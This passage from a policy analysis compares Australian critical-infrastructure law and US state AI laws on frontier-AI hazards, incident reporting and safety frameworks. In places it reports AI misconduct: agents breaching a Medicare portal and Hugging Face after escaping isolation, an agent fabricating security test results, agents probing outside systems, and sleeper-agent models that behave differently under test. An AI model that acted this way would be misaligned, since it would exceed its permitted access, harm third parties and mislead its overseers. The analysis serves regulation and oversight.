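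European law supplies that precedent. Article 20 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's 2022 law on cyber security in essential and important sectors, requires member states to ensure that a company's management body approves its measures for managing cyber risk, oversees how they are carried out and can be held liable for infringements. Members must also take training so that they can understand what they are approving. NIS2 protects network and information systems, a narrower task than protecting a whole power station or water network, and Article 20 does not require an annual report to the state. Australia instead has boards approve an account of the company's plan a year later, but a legislature could require them to approve both the plan and the account.

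### How the duty has worked

The reporting record is short. According to Maddocks, the government did not enforce the duty for 2022–23, so the first mandatory reports covered 2023–24.

The Australian Government's *Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026), an analysis of the costs and benefits of stricter rules, gives a partial count of the programs. On 2 February 2026 the Department of Home Affairs held 627 program records in nine of the thirteen asset classes, and 348 of them were for electricity. Companies with several assets may appear more than once. The count also leaves out entities that failed to file a required annual attestation, so it can't show what share of operators complied.

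The same analysis found that the duty had raised the baseline of risk management, but companies applied it unevenly. It identified inconsistent cyber controls, little knowledge of critical suppliers, and weak governance of personnel and physical security. The government could not quantify the harm the duty had prevented, because nobody can observe a prevented outage. It relied instead on the cost of compliance, what companies said in consultation, and an estimate of how much harm stricter rules would have to prevent to cover their cost.

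*Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026), which drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and discussions with more than 600 people, was more critical. Participants said the Act had made executives and boards more aware of weaknesses in their infrastructure, but they also found it confusing. More than half of survey respondents said their obligations were unclear, and 55.6 percent reported overlap with other regulation, according to the Department of Home Affairs' summary of the review.

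The review's criticism of self-attestation is the one most relevant to AI. Boards vouch for their own companies' programs, and participants accepted to some extent that a qualified outsider should check them. The regulator, the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, audits some companies, but the Department of Home Affairs concedes that it can't audit a broad range of regulated companies in each reporting cycle. A board may therefore approve its annual report for several years without independent evidence that the program works.

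Slay also called enforcement weak and recommended moving from a "light touch" to "the real enforcement of penalties". Some companies complained that they were paying to comply while their competitors were not. The opinions of people who work with a law are a poor measure of whether it prevents harm, but they deserve some weight on enforcement, because businesses usually have little reason to ask for more penalties.

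The review also found that the Act's focus on cyber security drew attention away from physical security, personnel and supply chains, even though the duty is meant to cover all hazards. The Rules may have contributed to this by setting published benchmarks only for cyber security, since companies and auditors tend to concentrate on what they can check. An AI law could repeat the problem if it set a precise test for one hazard, such as biological weapons, and described the others only in general terms.

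### The 2026 changes and proposals

The government had already begun to tighten the Rules. The Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre's *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program* summarises amendments that took effect on 10 June 2026 for nine of the thirteen classes, not including data storage or processing. Operators must address new material risks, including foreign ownership and the use of emerging technology, by June 2027. By June 2028 they must also reach a higher level of cyber maturity, run background checks, map their supply chains, assess vendors and separate critical systems from the rest of their networks. Clayton Utz's *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules* describes this as a shift from a principles-based program towards more prescriptive expectations.

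The government accepted all six of Slay's recommendations in principle. It then proposed changes to the Act in the Department of Home Affairs' consultation, which closed on 31 July 2026. The table shows the proposals that would most affect the program and the report. None of them was law when the consultation opened.

| Matter | Act as of June 2026 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the program | No clear requirement | The governing body, or in some cases a senior manager, approves the program and any changes |
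| Review | "On a regular basis" | At least every 24 months, and sooner after events such as a significant cyber incident |
| Independent assurance | Not required | At least every three years, with a report to the governing body and the regulator |
| Content of the annual report | Largely fixed in the Act | Set in an approved form, with the questions published in advance |
| Use of the report as evidence | Not admissible against the company in civil penalty proceedings under the Act | Admissible |
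| Maximum penalty for failures in the program | 200 penalty units | 500 penalty units |

The proposal on approval would bring the Australian model much closer to a board-approved AI framework. The department argues that a program can become a mere compliance document if boards and senior managers have no part in it, and the same could happen at an AI company. The exception for senior managers could weaken the change considerably, depending on how often companies are allowed to use it.

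The independent reviewer would examine whether the program is well designed, whether the company has carried it out and whether it works. The reviewer would also check whether the written program and its supporting records match what the company does. If the reviewer found material deficiencies, the company would have to send the regulator a plan to correct them. A company with lower risks could use its own internal auditors if they had no part in designing or running the program. The department expects these reviews to be the largest continuing cost and expects smaller and regional operators to have the most trouble finding qualified reviewers.

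At present, a regulator who reads an admission in a report may have to use compulsory powers to obtain the same facts again, which is slow. Allowing reports as evidence would avoid this, but lawyers will want to edit any admission that can support a penalty. The department says that voluntary disclosure and prompt repairs would still count in a company's favour, and it asked whether some safeguards should remain. Protecting honest admissions, but not false or misleading reports, would seem a sensible compromise.

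The consultation paper also proposes changing the definition of a cyber security incident to make clear that it includes unauthorised access through an AI agent, and some cases in which an authorised AI system causes cyber-related harm after someone compromises it or control of it fails. The change would mainly affect incident reporting.

Directors' and business groups object that prescriptive rules encourage a compliance mindset, in which managers work through the controls the law requires and stop looking for dangers those controls don't address. This objection is serious for an all-hazards duty because the duty relies on the operator to think about what could go wrong.

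The review partly supports this worry. Slay observed that most of the people immersed in complying with the Act had no emotional connection to protecting the country, and she wanted a law that aims at better security instead of paperwork. But these attitudes had developed under the older, looser Rules, so prescription can't be their only cause. A company can also treat a broad duty as form-filling, particularly if it expects nobody to check. The Australian Government considered but rejected relying on guidance alone, because companies would take up voluntary measures unevenly, especially where these required new equipment or spending that a price regulator had to approve.

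The objection is most persuasive against long lists of technical controls. It is weaker against requiring a board to approve the program or an independent reviewer to test whether it works, because neither requirement dictates which safeguards the company chooses. For AI developers, whose methods change faster than a water utility's, a law that required approval and testing but let the company choose most safeguards would keep more of the benefit of an all-hazards duty.

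## Listing the hazards and finding the ones the duties leave out

An all-hazards duty protects an asset from anything that might harm it, but most of the dangers people associate with AI are harms the asset might cause to others. If someone uses a model to plan a biological attack, the model has worked, the servers are undamaged and no secret has leaked. The company could comply fully with an all-hazards duty without mentioning such attacks in its risk program.

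The Australian duty covers only hazards with a relevant impact, meaning an effect on the asset's own availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality. "All hazards" therefore means every cause of harm to the asset. Protecting a dam in this way also protects the people downstream, because the dam has to burst before it can drown them. An AI model can do great harm without failing, so a duty like this would cover only some of the hazards of AI.

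### Which data centres and models the Australian Act covers

Many AI facilities may fall outside the Australian Act altogether. Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*, which the Australian charity submitted to Slay's review in December 2025, sets out the problem. (SOCI is short for Security of Critical Infrastructure.)

Under section 12F of the Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026), a data centre is critical only if it meets several conditions. Its owner or operator must be in the business of storing or processing data for others. That business must use the facility "wholly or primarily" to serve governments or the operators of other critical assets, and must know that it is doing so. The service must also relate to *business critical data*, such as personal information about at least 20,000 people or the information needed to run a critical asset.

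These conditions depend on who the customers are and what they store. That suited hospitals moving patient records to rented servers, because the servers became part of the hospitals' equipment, but it makes less sense for a facility that trains one model for everybody. Good Ancestors gives the example of a 550-megawatt data centre that OpenAI and the Australian company NEXTDC plan to build in Sydney for A$7 billion. During training, the customer is OpenAI. Once the model is in use, hospitals and banks may rely on it, but so will students and small businesses. The facility might also hold little besides model weights, which may not count as business critical data.

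The argument is persuasive for training but less certain for a facility that runs finished models, because whether such a facility meets the conditions depends on contracts that outsiders can't see. A data centre that sold most of its capacity to government departments and banks could well meet them.

The operator of a data centre outside section 12F needs no risk program and sends no annual report, and the government can't order it to act in a crisis. In a scenario that Good Ancestors describes, saboteurs disable the cooling at a Tasmanian data centre in midsummer. The model running there goes offline, along with the hospital diagnostic tools and bank fraud checks that depend on it. The government can direct the hospitals and banks, but not the data centre's operator.

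Good Ancestors also points out that the Act doesn't cover AI models themselves. None of its asset classes fits them, but the minister may be able to fill this gap. The Act's definition of an asset includes computer programs and computer data, and the minister can add assets by rule. To do so, the minister must be satisfied that the asset is critical to the country's stability, defence or security and that it relates to one of eleven listed sectors, which include data storage and processing. The minister could therefore probably add the Sydney data centre, and perhaps a model stored there, without new legislation. But the Act excludes assets outside Australia, with narrow exceptions for some satellites and submarine cables, so the minister couldn't add model weights on servers in California, however many Australians use them.

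Other countries have chosen conditions that suit AI better. According to Good Ancestors, the United Kingdom covers data centres above a set capacity, and Singapore considers how many businesses a disruption would affect. Either condition could cover a large AI data centre, regardless of who its customers are.

### Hazards to the developer's own systems

If the minister filled the gap, and a developer's data centre and the models in it became critical assets, the developer would have to manage the material risks to those assets.

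The duty would cover *theft of model weights*, because copying the weights breaches the confidentiality of data stored in the asset. The program must deal with both outside intruders and dishonest staff. However, the duty may require too little protection. An operator judges a risk by its likelihood and its impact on the asset, so a developer might count the loss of a valuable secret but not the harm the thief could do to other people. If the model can help build weapons, that harm could be much greater than the developer's loss.

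The duty was designed for *sabotage and outages* and covers them fully. A developer would have to protect its power and cooling, plan for supplier failures and prepare to restore service.

*Poisoned training data* is only partly covered. Someone who poisons a model plants material in its training data so that it learns a hidden behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. If the attacker breaks into the developer's files, this is an ordinary cyber hazard. But developers also collect text from the public internet, where anyone can plant material without a break-in. The duty then applies only if the minister defines the model, and not just the data centre, as a critical asset, because the poison damages the model's integrity while the data centre keeps working normally.

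### Hazards to other people

An infrastructure duty on the developer does not cover *misuse for biological or cyber attacks*. Infrastructure duties on potential targets give some protection against cyber attacks, since a power company must defend itself against hackers whether or not they use AI. Nobody has an equivalent duty to defend the public against a new pathogen. Infrastructure operators plan for pandemics, but only to keep their own services running when staff are ill.

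*Loss of control* means that a model acts in ways its operators can't predict, monitor or stop. The duty applies if the model locks staff out of the data centre, because the Rules treat a substantial loss of access to a critical component as a material risk. An attack by the model on somebody else's computers that doesn't affect its own data centre has no relevant impact, so the duty doesn't cover it. Global Shield Australia, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, warned in its submission to Slay's review that operators may not identify or address loss of control under the existing Rules. Its concern is reasonable even for the part the Rules do cover, because the Rules were written with faulty equipment and hostile people in mind.

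Some *models behave differently when tested*. Infrastructure law has had no reason to deal with this, because equipment such as a pump runs the same way whether or not it is being inspected. Good Ancestors refers to research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally during testing and reveal a harmful behaviour later. The duty leaves this hazard out, because a developer could pass every security audit in the infrastructure Rules without knowing that its safety tests were misleading.

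*Risky internal use* covers anything from letting a model write the company's code to letting it run experiments unsupervised. Good Ancestors' *Strengthening CIRMP Rules to Address Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 submission on the rules for critical infrastructure risk management programs, gives two examples. In one, an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) invents the results of a security test, which leaves its company's network exposed. In the other, an agent that should be monitoring a network starts probing other organisations' systems. The infrastructure duty would cover the invented results but not the probing. The duty's rules on staff don't help much, because the Act defines a critical worker as an individual. They require a suitability assessment for an engineer with access to a critical component, but not for an agent with the same access.

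Finally, a developer may make an *irreversible release of weights* by publishing them for anyone to download. Users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. An infrastructure duty doesn't cover this decision, because the developer gives up confidentiality on purpose and its own systems keep working.

### What the AI laws treat as catastrophic

The state AI laws start from harm to other people, so they cover many hazards that infrastructure law does not cover. Two definitions limit their scope. The three acts share a template, so California's wording is the best place to look for gaps.

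California defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
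- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also includes theft of weights, tampering with weights, and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This doesn't require an injury, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

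These definitions clearly cover biological misuse, but they cover cyber misuse only in part, because the listed cause is an attack without meaningful human oversight. An attack directed by a criminal who uses the model as a skilled assistant may therefore fall outside the list, however much damage it does. Good Ancestors cites an example from a 2025 report, in which Anthropic described people with only basic coding skills using its Claude models for large-scale extortion.

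The treatment of stolen weights is also odd. A large developer must explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, but if a foreign government copies them, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt. By then the warning has lost most of its value, because officials could have used the time to prepare. Loss of control also doesn't have to be reported until someone is hurt.

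The acts address the risk that a model can recognise when it is being tested mainly through the rule on deception. A framework must describe how the company assesses its models, but the company decides whether to check that a model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The acts give internal use more attention by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. A release of weights is reviewed beforehand, like any deployment, but a yearly review can do little about it afterwards.

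The duties largely leave out poisoned training data. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scored the act against ten principles and gave it zero for data stewardship, because it has no provisions on the source or quality of training data. The principles cover much more than catastrophic risk, so a low score doesn't mean the act fails at what its drafters intended, but it does show that they left this hazard to the developers.

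### Harms outside the statutory definitions

Some gaps in the AI laws are not specific to any one hazard. The framework duty does not cover a model trained with too little compute, even if the model is dangerous. A serious harm can also be too small to be covered, such as a cyberattack that closes one hospital for a week and contributes to ten deaths.

A harm can also be large enough to meet the definition of catastrophic risk but fall outside it because of its cause. Suppose a model managing a power grid misreads a fault and causes a blackout that kills 60 people. The model did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control, and an honest mistake is not murder or assault. The risk of such an accident would therefore probably not count as catastrophic, even though the death toll exceeds the definition's threshold. The grid's operator would have to manage the danger under infrastructure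 law, but the developer would not have to mention it in a safety framework.

The words "single incident" exclude *cumulative social harm*, which builds up from many small events. If criminals used a model to steal $2,000 from each of a million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Slower changes, such as people losing skills they have handed over to AI, fit the definition even less. Infrastructure law doesn't cover these harms either, unless they affect an asset.

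*Failures across several developers* are hard for both kinds of law to cover. Each company writes about its own models, so two frameworks could both be sound while nobody has considered how the companies' agents might interact. Infrastructure operators must consider their dependence on suppliers, but each sees only its own part of the system. Global Shield Australia proposes that the government assess risks across all critical infrastructure at least every three years, arguing that only the government can see failures that spread between sectors. The same reasoning supports having a regulator read all the developers' frameworks together.

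Infrastructure law is clearly better at handling *dependence on a model that goes offline*. An outage matches none of California's listed causes, because a model that has stopped isn't doing anything. Infrastructure operators, by contrast, must plan for the loss of a supplier. Global Shield Australia thinks Australia is entering a stage in which most critical sectors rely on AI but could recover from a major failure in days. It expects a later stage in which recovery takes weeks or months and no substitute is ready. This is an advocacy group's forecast, and it doesn't include a count of the operators who already depend on a model. The group also warns about *silent failures*, a risk that doesn't depend on the forecast. Ordinary software often crashes visibly, while a faulty AI system may go on producing slightly wrong answers for days, so an operator may not realise that it needs to use its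 outage plan.

The EU's Code of Practice leaves fewer of these gaps. It requires signatories to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation, and to look for other systemic risks. Because it sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count, it is better suited to cumulative harm, but a developer and a regulator could disagree for a long time about whether a gradual change in society is a systemic risk.

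The table compares the two kinds of duty. The infrastructure column shows what would apply if the law covered the developer's data centre and models, which at present it mostly doesn't.

| Hazard | Infrastructure duty | State AI laws, on California's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Fully, although the operator may ignore harm to outsiders | Partly: the framework covers unreleased weights, but a theft is reportable only after death or injury |
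| Sabotage and outage | Fully | Not at all, unless a listed cause is involved |
| Poisoned training data | Partly: depends on whether the model is an asset | Partly: only through the catastrophic risks that may follow |
| Biological misuse | Not at all | Fully, at catastrophic scale |
| Cyber misuse | Not at all for the developer, but critical infrastructure operators must defend their assets | Partly: attacks without meaningful human oversight |
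| Loss of control | Partly: when the model harms the asset | Partly: at catastrophic scale, with late reporting |
| Different behaviour when tested | Not at all | Partly: some deception of the developer is reportable |
| Risky internal use | Partly: when it harms the asset | Partly: catastrophic risks only |
| Irreversible release of weights | Not at all | Partly: review before release |
| Deadly malfunction in ordinary use | Partly: the operator using the model must manage it | Not at all, unless a listed cause is involved |
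| Cumulative social harm | Not at all | Not at all |
| Failures across several developers | Partly: each operator considers its own suppliers | Not at all, beyond each company's own models |
| Society's dependence on a model | Largely, for operators of critical assets | Not at all |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent whose model was still in training broke into a health portal that was part of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found that the agent had also breached three other government websites, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

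The infrastructure duty might not have applied even to the portal. The Act excludes Commonwealth-owned assets unless the minister has declared or prescribed them as critical. If the portal had been critical, its operator would have needed a program to prevent unauthorised access from any source, which could have led to better defences. OpenAI would still have had no duty, because the portal wasn't its asset.

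California's act already applied to OpenAI and required it to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from models that get around their controls during internal use. A thorough framework would have covered what a model in training could reach on the internet. But the act lets the company choose its safeguards, and a developer could treat the exposure of some files on a foreign website as far below the level of risk the framework has to address.

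Neither duty would have worked well after the breach. The operator of a critical asset in Australia must report most cyber incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, or within 12 hours if the incident significantly affects the asset's availability. Those deadlines are of little use when only the intruder's developer knows what happened, and OpenAI knew about this breach months before it told the government.

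Nobody had died or been injured, so under California law the breach would have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether it had. Even if the breach had counted, OpenAI would have reported it to California officials, not to the Australian government.

OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the decision to notify had been up to them, and that they would welcome a legal requirement. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also said that chief executive Sam Altman hadn't known about the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September, although others at the company had. A duty to report therefore needs a matching duty to pass the news up inside the company.

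The government's response addresses harm to outsiders more directly than either existing duty. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's publication, reported that the government had accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. They include considering changes to the criminal law. One option is an offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct after the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence would cover harm of any size or cause, but it would apply only after the harm occurred, so it would complement a framework but couldn't replace one.

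### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company discovered four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

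Even if Hugging Face were an Australian asset, section 12F would probably leave it out, because it serves developers in general, not mainly governments or operators of critical assets. If the Act did cover it, the duty would fit the case well. Hugging Face would have had to prepare for intruders, and the reporting deadline would have started promptly because it noticed the attack itself. But an infrastructure duty would not have made OpenAI keep the agents contained.

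The AI law deals more directly with the cause. California's list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, so OpenAI's framework had to address the risk of a catastrophic one. Such an attack could obviously begin in an evaluation of hacking skill. The act is again weaker after the event, because this attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have had to report it as deception of the developer. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't clearly apply, because the agents were supposed to demonstrate hacking, not to evade OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI would first have had to decide that the agents' behaviour was deceptive and that it increased the risk of catastrophe, and a company is not well placed to judge either question during an embarrassing investigation.

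Both breaches would be much easier to classify if developers had to report every case in which their models accessed someone else's systems without authorisation, whatever the damage. Global Shield Australia's submission suggests a narrower duty for providers to report when their systems are used to cause serious harm. That duty might not have covered the Medicare breach, whose direct implications Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described as minor. Good Ancestors' *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026) comes closer by including near misses, but it concentrates on failures that affect critical infrastructure and accepts that reporting could be voluntary at first.

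### Whether the existing headings can stretch

Defenders of the existing infrastructure law can reply that AI doesn't need a list of its own. The four headings are broad, and the minister can specify new material risks by rule, which is far quicker than passing a statute. The minister must consult for at least 28 days first, unless a threat to an asset is imminent, in which case no consultation is needed.

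Good Ancestors applied this idea in February 2026 with two proposals that needed no change to the Act. It asked the government to apply its stricter program rules to data centres and to publish guidance on the risks AI poses to critical assets.

The government didn't adopt the proposal on data centres, which remain under the older rules only. Global Shield Australia had also asked for the stricter rules to cover data centres, and for hosting and training advanced models to count as a material risk. The wider coverage would have applied only to data centres that already satisfy section 12F, so it probably still wouldn't have included the planned Sydney facility.

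The stricter rules might also have done less than Good Ancestors hoped. Good Ancestors describes a foreign actor who rents computing power in Sydney, trains a model for cyberattacks and uses it against Australian banks. It expects the rule on foreign ownership, control and influence to make the data centre consider such customers. But the draft rule in the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on the Exposure Draft of the Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program* (2026) concerns compromise or impairment of the asset's functions, and this customer's attacks on banks would not impair the data centre.

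The proposal for guidance has a stronger basis in the Rules. The regulator's summary of the stricter rules lists deploying advanced technology and the use of such technology as two new material risks, and both clearly include AI. The draft makes clear that the second means use against the asset. Good Ancestors suggests two examples that an operator could apply immediately: a system that reports normal operation while a grid is failing, and an attacker who manipulates a water utility's AI to suppress contamination alerts. The two risks easily extend to these examples because each involves harm to the asset.

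However, broad headings don't guarantee that operators will think of the right hazards. According to the Office of Impact Analysis (2026), emerging technologies were among the developments that had exposed weaknesses in operators' risk management under the existing Rules. Specific guidance would help and would cost much less than a new law.

A rule probably can't turn a duty to protect assets into a duty to protect the public from harm the assets cause. The minister may decide which risks count as material, but the Act still defines the program by its purpose of protecting assets from relevant impacts. A rule that required a data centre to prevent biological attacks on the public would invite a legal challenge. To cover such risks, Parliament would have to widen the definition of relevant impact or put a separate duty on developers. A separate duty seems better, because a data centre operator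 often can't see what its customers' models are doing, while the developer can test them.

The organisations bound by the two duties would also need to share information. A water utility can't judge the risk of installing a model without knowing what the model can do and how it has failed in testing, and Good Ancestors told the government in April 2026 that operators don't have this information. Safety frameworks and published test results could supply some of it. But a framework confined to catastrophic risk won't cover how often a model misses a contaminated sample, so a developer that sells to critical infrastructure operators should have to list ordinary unreliability among its hazards.

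## Writing the safety framework

To reduce the hazards it lists, a safety framework has to state how the company will recognise a dangerous model, which safeguards it will then add, and who can stop a release. Most existing frameworks cover these steps in some form, but they often leave the company to define its terms later.

### From a risk to a decision

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer that follows the EU's code of practice. In a later version, METR warns that it doesn't consider the document state of the art or believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template is still a good guide to a framework's parts and the order in which they apply.

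A framework begins with *risk domains*. The template uses the four that the EU's code requires, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and the company adds others if they could cause significant harm at scale. A company that excludes a domain should explain why. Cohere, for example, excludes self-replicating AI because it considers the research on it immature. However, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers give no reasons for their exclusions.

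For each domain, the template requires at least one *capability threshold* beyond what the company's models can already do, so that the company chooses the safeguards before it needs them.

An *evaluation* then checks whether a model has reached the threshold. A model may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, so evaluators also test versions without trained refusals and give them suitable tools. The template calls for tests each time *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better training methods) doubles, and before the model receives new tools. Anthropic's 2025 policy required full testing after a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind sets alert levels below its thresholds. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, the company tested more often and introduced its safeguards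 earlier.

The framework must link each threshold to particular *safeguards*. Some have to be in place before the company develops the model further, because a thief can steal an unreleased model. Others, such as filters on users' requests, can wait until release. In the same comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's 2025 framework listed safeguards without connecting them to its thresholds. A model could therefore cross a threshold without the company having to do anything new.

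Some risk will remain, and the company should state how much it accepts. Ideally it gives both a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. None of the twelve developers in the assessment does this. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

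Finally, the framework names the people who make these decisions and explains how the company can change the document. METR's template gives each version a number, a date and a log of what changed and why. The company reassesses the framework every year, as the EU's code requires, and after an incident or near miss that suggests the risks are no longer acceptable.

### One clause written twice

Suppose that Ash, the invented developer with $800 million in revenue, drafts a clause on cyberattacks. Its first attempt reads:

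> Ash regularly evaluates its models for advanced cyber capabilities. If a model provides meaningful uplift to malicious actors, Ash will apply appropriate safeguards and may consider delaying deployment until its leadership judges the risk acceptable.

It would be almost impossible to prove that Ash had broken this promise, because Ash decides what counts as meaningful and appropriate, and it can "consider" a delay by discussing one for five minutes. Both "meaningful uplift" and "may consider" appear in real documents, according to the assessment of twelve frameworks.

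The second version borrows its threshold from METR. The other figures are illustrative.

> A model reaches Cyber Level 1 if it can solve, at the first attempt, at least half of the offensive security tasks that take a median human expert eight hours. An outside evaluator, named in the annex, keeps 40 such tasks secret from Ash and uses them to test a version of the model without trained refusals whenever effective compute doubles, and again before release. Ash treats a score of 16 or more as reaching the level. Before developing such a model further, Ash protects its weights to RAND Security Level 3. Before release, Ash verifies the identity of every customer who uses the model's advanced cyber functions, and outside testers must succeed in fewer than 10 of 1,000 attempts to get past its filters. Ash also publishes its estimate of the chance that the model will enable cyberattacks causing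 more than $500 million in damage within a year, and releases the model only if the estimate is below 1 percent. Ash does not release the model until the chief risk officer certifies in writing that Ash has met these conditions. If Ash changes these rules, it publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons 30 days before the change takes effect. The change does not apply to models that have already reached the level.

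Level 3, defined by the American research organisation RAND, is meant to stop most malicious attackers from stealing a model's weights. An outsider could check nearly every line of this clause using the evaluator's report and Ash's records.

Without the words "at the first attempt", Ash could easily put the same model above or below the threshold by changing how many attempts it counted. A model that solves each task 40 percent of the time would solve about 78 percent of the tasks if it had three independent attempts at each.

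The score of 16 allows for bad luck in testing. A model with a 55 percent chance of solving each task is over the threshold, but it would score below 20 on a 40-task test about one time in five, and below 16 only about one time in fifty. But a model with a 40 percent chance on each task, well under the threshold, would trigger the safeguards more than half the time. Ash could reduce both kinds of error by using more tasks, but eight-hour tasks are expensive to write.

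The estimate of remaining risk is the hardest part to check. An outsider can see whether Ash published a number below 1 percent, but there is little past experience for judging whether the number is right. Publishing it still lets other experts challenge the assumptions behind it.

The clause would also need regular revision. METR proposed its eight-hour threshold in August 2025. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and written working attacks without human guidance. Ash would now need a second, higher level with stronger safeguards.

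### How good the existing frameworks are

The twelve-developer assessment used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary commitment), with 10 percent for a bare mention and 50 percent for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

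Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Applying safeguards and monitoring them | 21% | 54% |
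| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column combines the highest score any developer achieved on each criterion. For governance, the best practices earn a high score but few companies have adopted them, so most could improve by copying their peers. Thresholds are harder to improve, because even the best practices together earn only 39 percent, and the methods that would earn more may not exist yet.

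No developer set a clearly measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past them. Nine of the twelve developers scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since the other industries have had decades to develop their practices. The combined score of 54 percent is a fairer target because at least one developer has already written each of the commitments behind it. But 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five leading developers. A company with less capable models can promise more because it is less likely to have to keep the promise soon. The nonprofit SaferAI, which produced the assessment, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. SaferAI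 disclosed this, but it is still a reason to treat that ranking with some caution.

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers newer versions and uses evidence up to 3 June. Its expert reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Among the companies without a framework, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai received a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams.

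The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely numerical, so the public can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds and judged xAI's "effectively non-binding" because the company hadn't defined who had authority to act on them.

Both rankings place Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks highest. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the index borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, although a separate panel assigned the grades. The panel also had no fixed weights within each subject, so two reviewers could reasonably give the same document different grades.

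Both exercises mainly measure what companies have written. xAI promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Another company might take precautions that it never mentions in its framework. A company also earns credit under the SaferAI criteria for having a threshold, even one too high to catch a dangerous model. A high score therefore means that outsiders have more promises to check, but it is weak evidence that the company keeps them or that its models are safe.

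The scores also go out of date quickly. The assessment used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April.

### Vague thresholds, discretion and weaker revisions

A threshold doesn't always need a number. One of Meta's thresholds is a fully automated attack on a company network that has all its security updates and requires a second proof of identity at login. Security experts could probably agree on whether a model had carried out such an attack. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself does use numbers. A model reaches it by producing an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

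Google DeepMind, by contrast, made its threshold for weapons less specific in September 2025. The earlier version referred to particular kinds of dangerous help, such as laboratory protocols with both peaceful and military uses. According to the SaferAI assessment, the new version refers instead to "uplift in reference scenarios", so readers would need to know the scenarios and how much uplift counts to tell when the threshold is met.

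Even a precise threshold may not constrain a developer that can choose whether to act on it. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it could keep a dangerous system running without violating the framework.

Developers have a reasonable case for some discretion, because they are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and a fixed rule could require a safeguard that turns out to be useless. A framework can allow for this by letting a named person make an exception, who must record the reasons, inform the regulator and set an end date. The company keeps its flexibility, and outsiders can see how often it makes exceptions.

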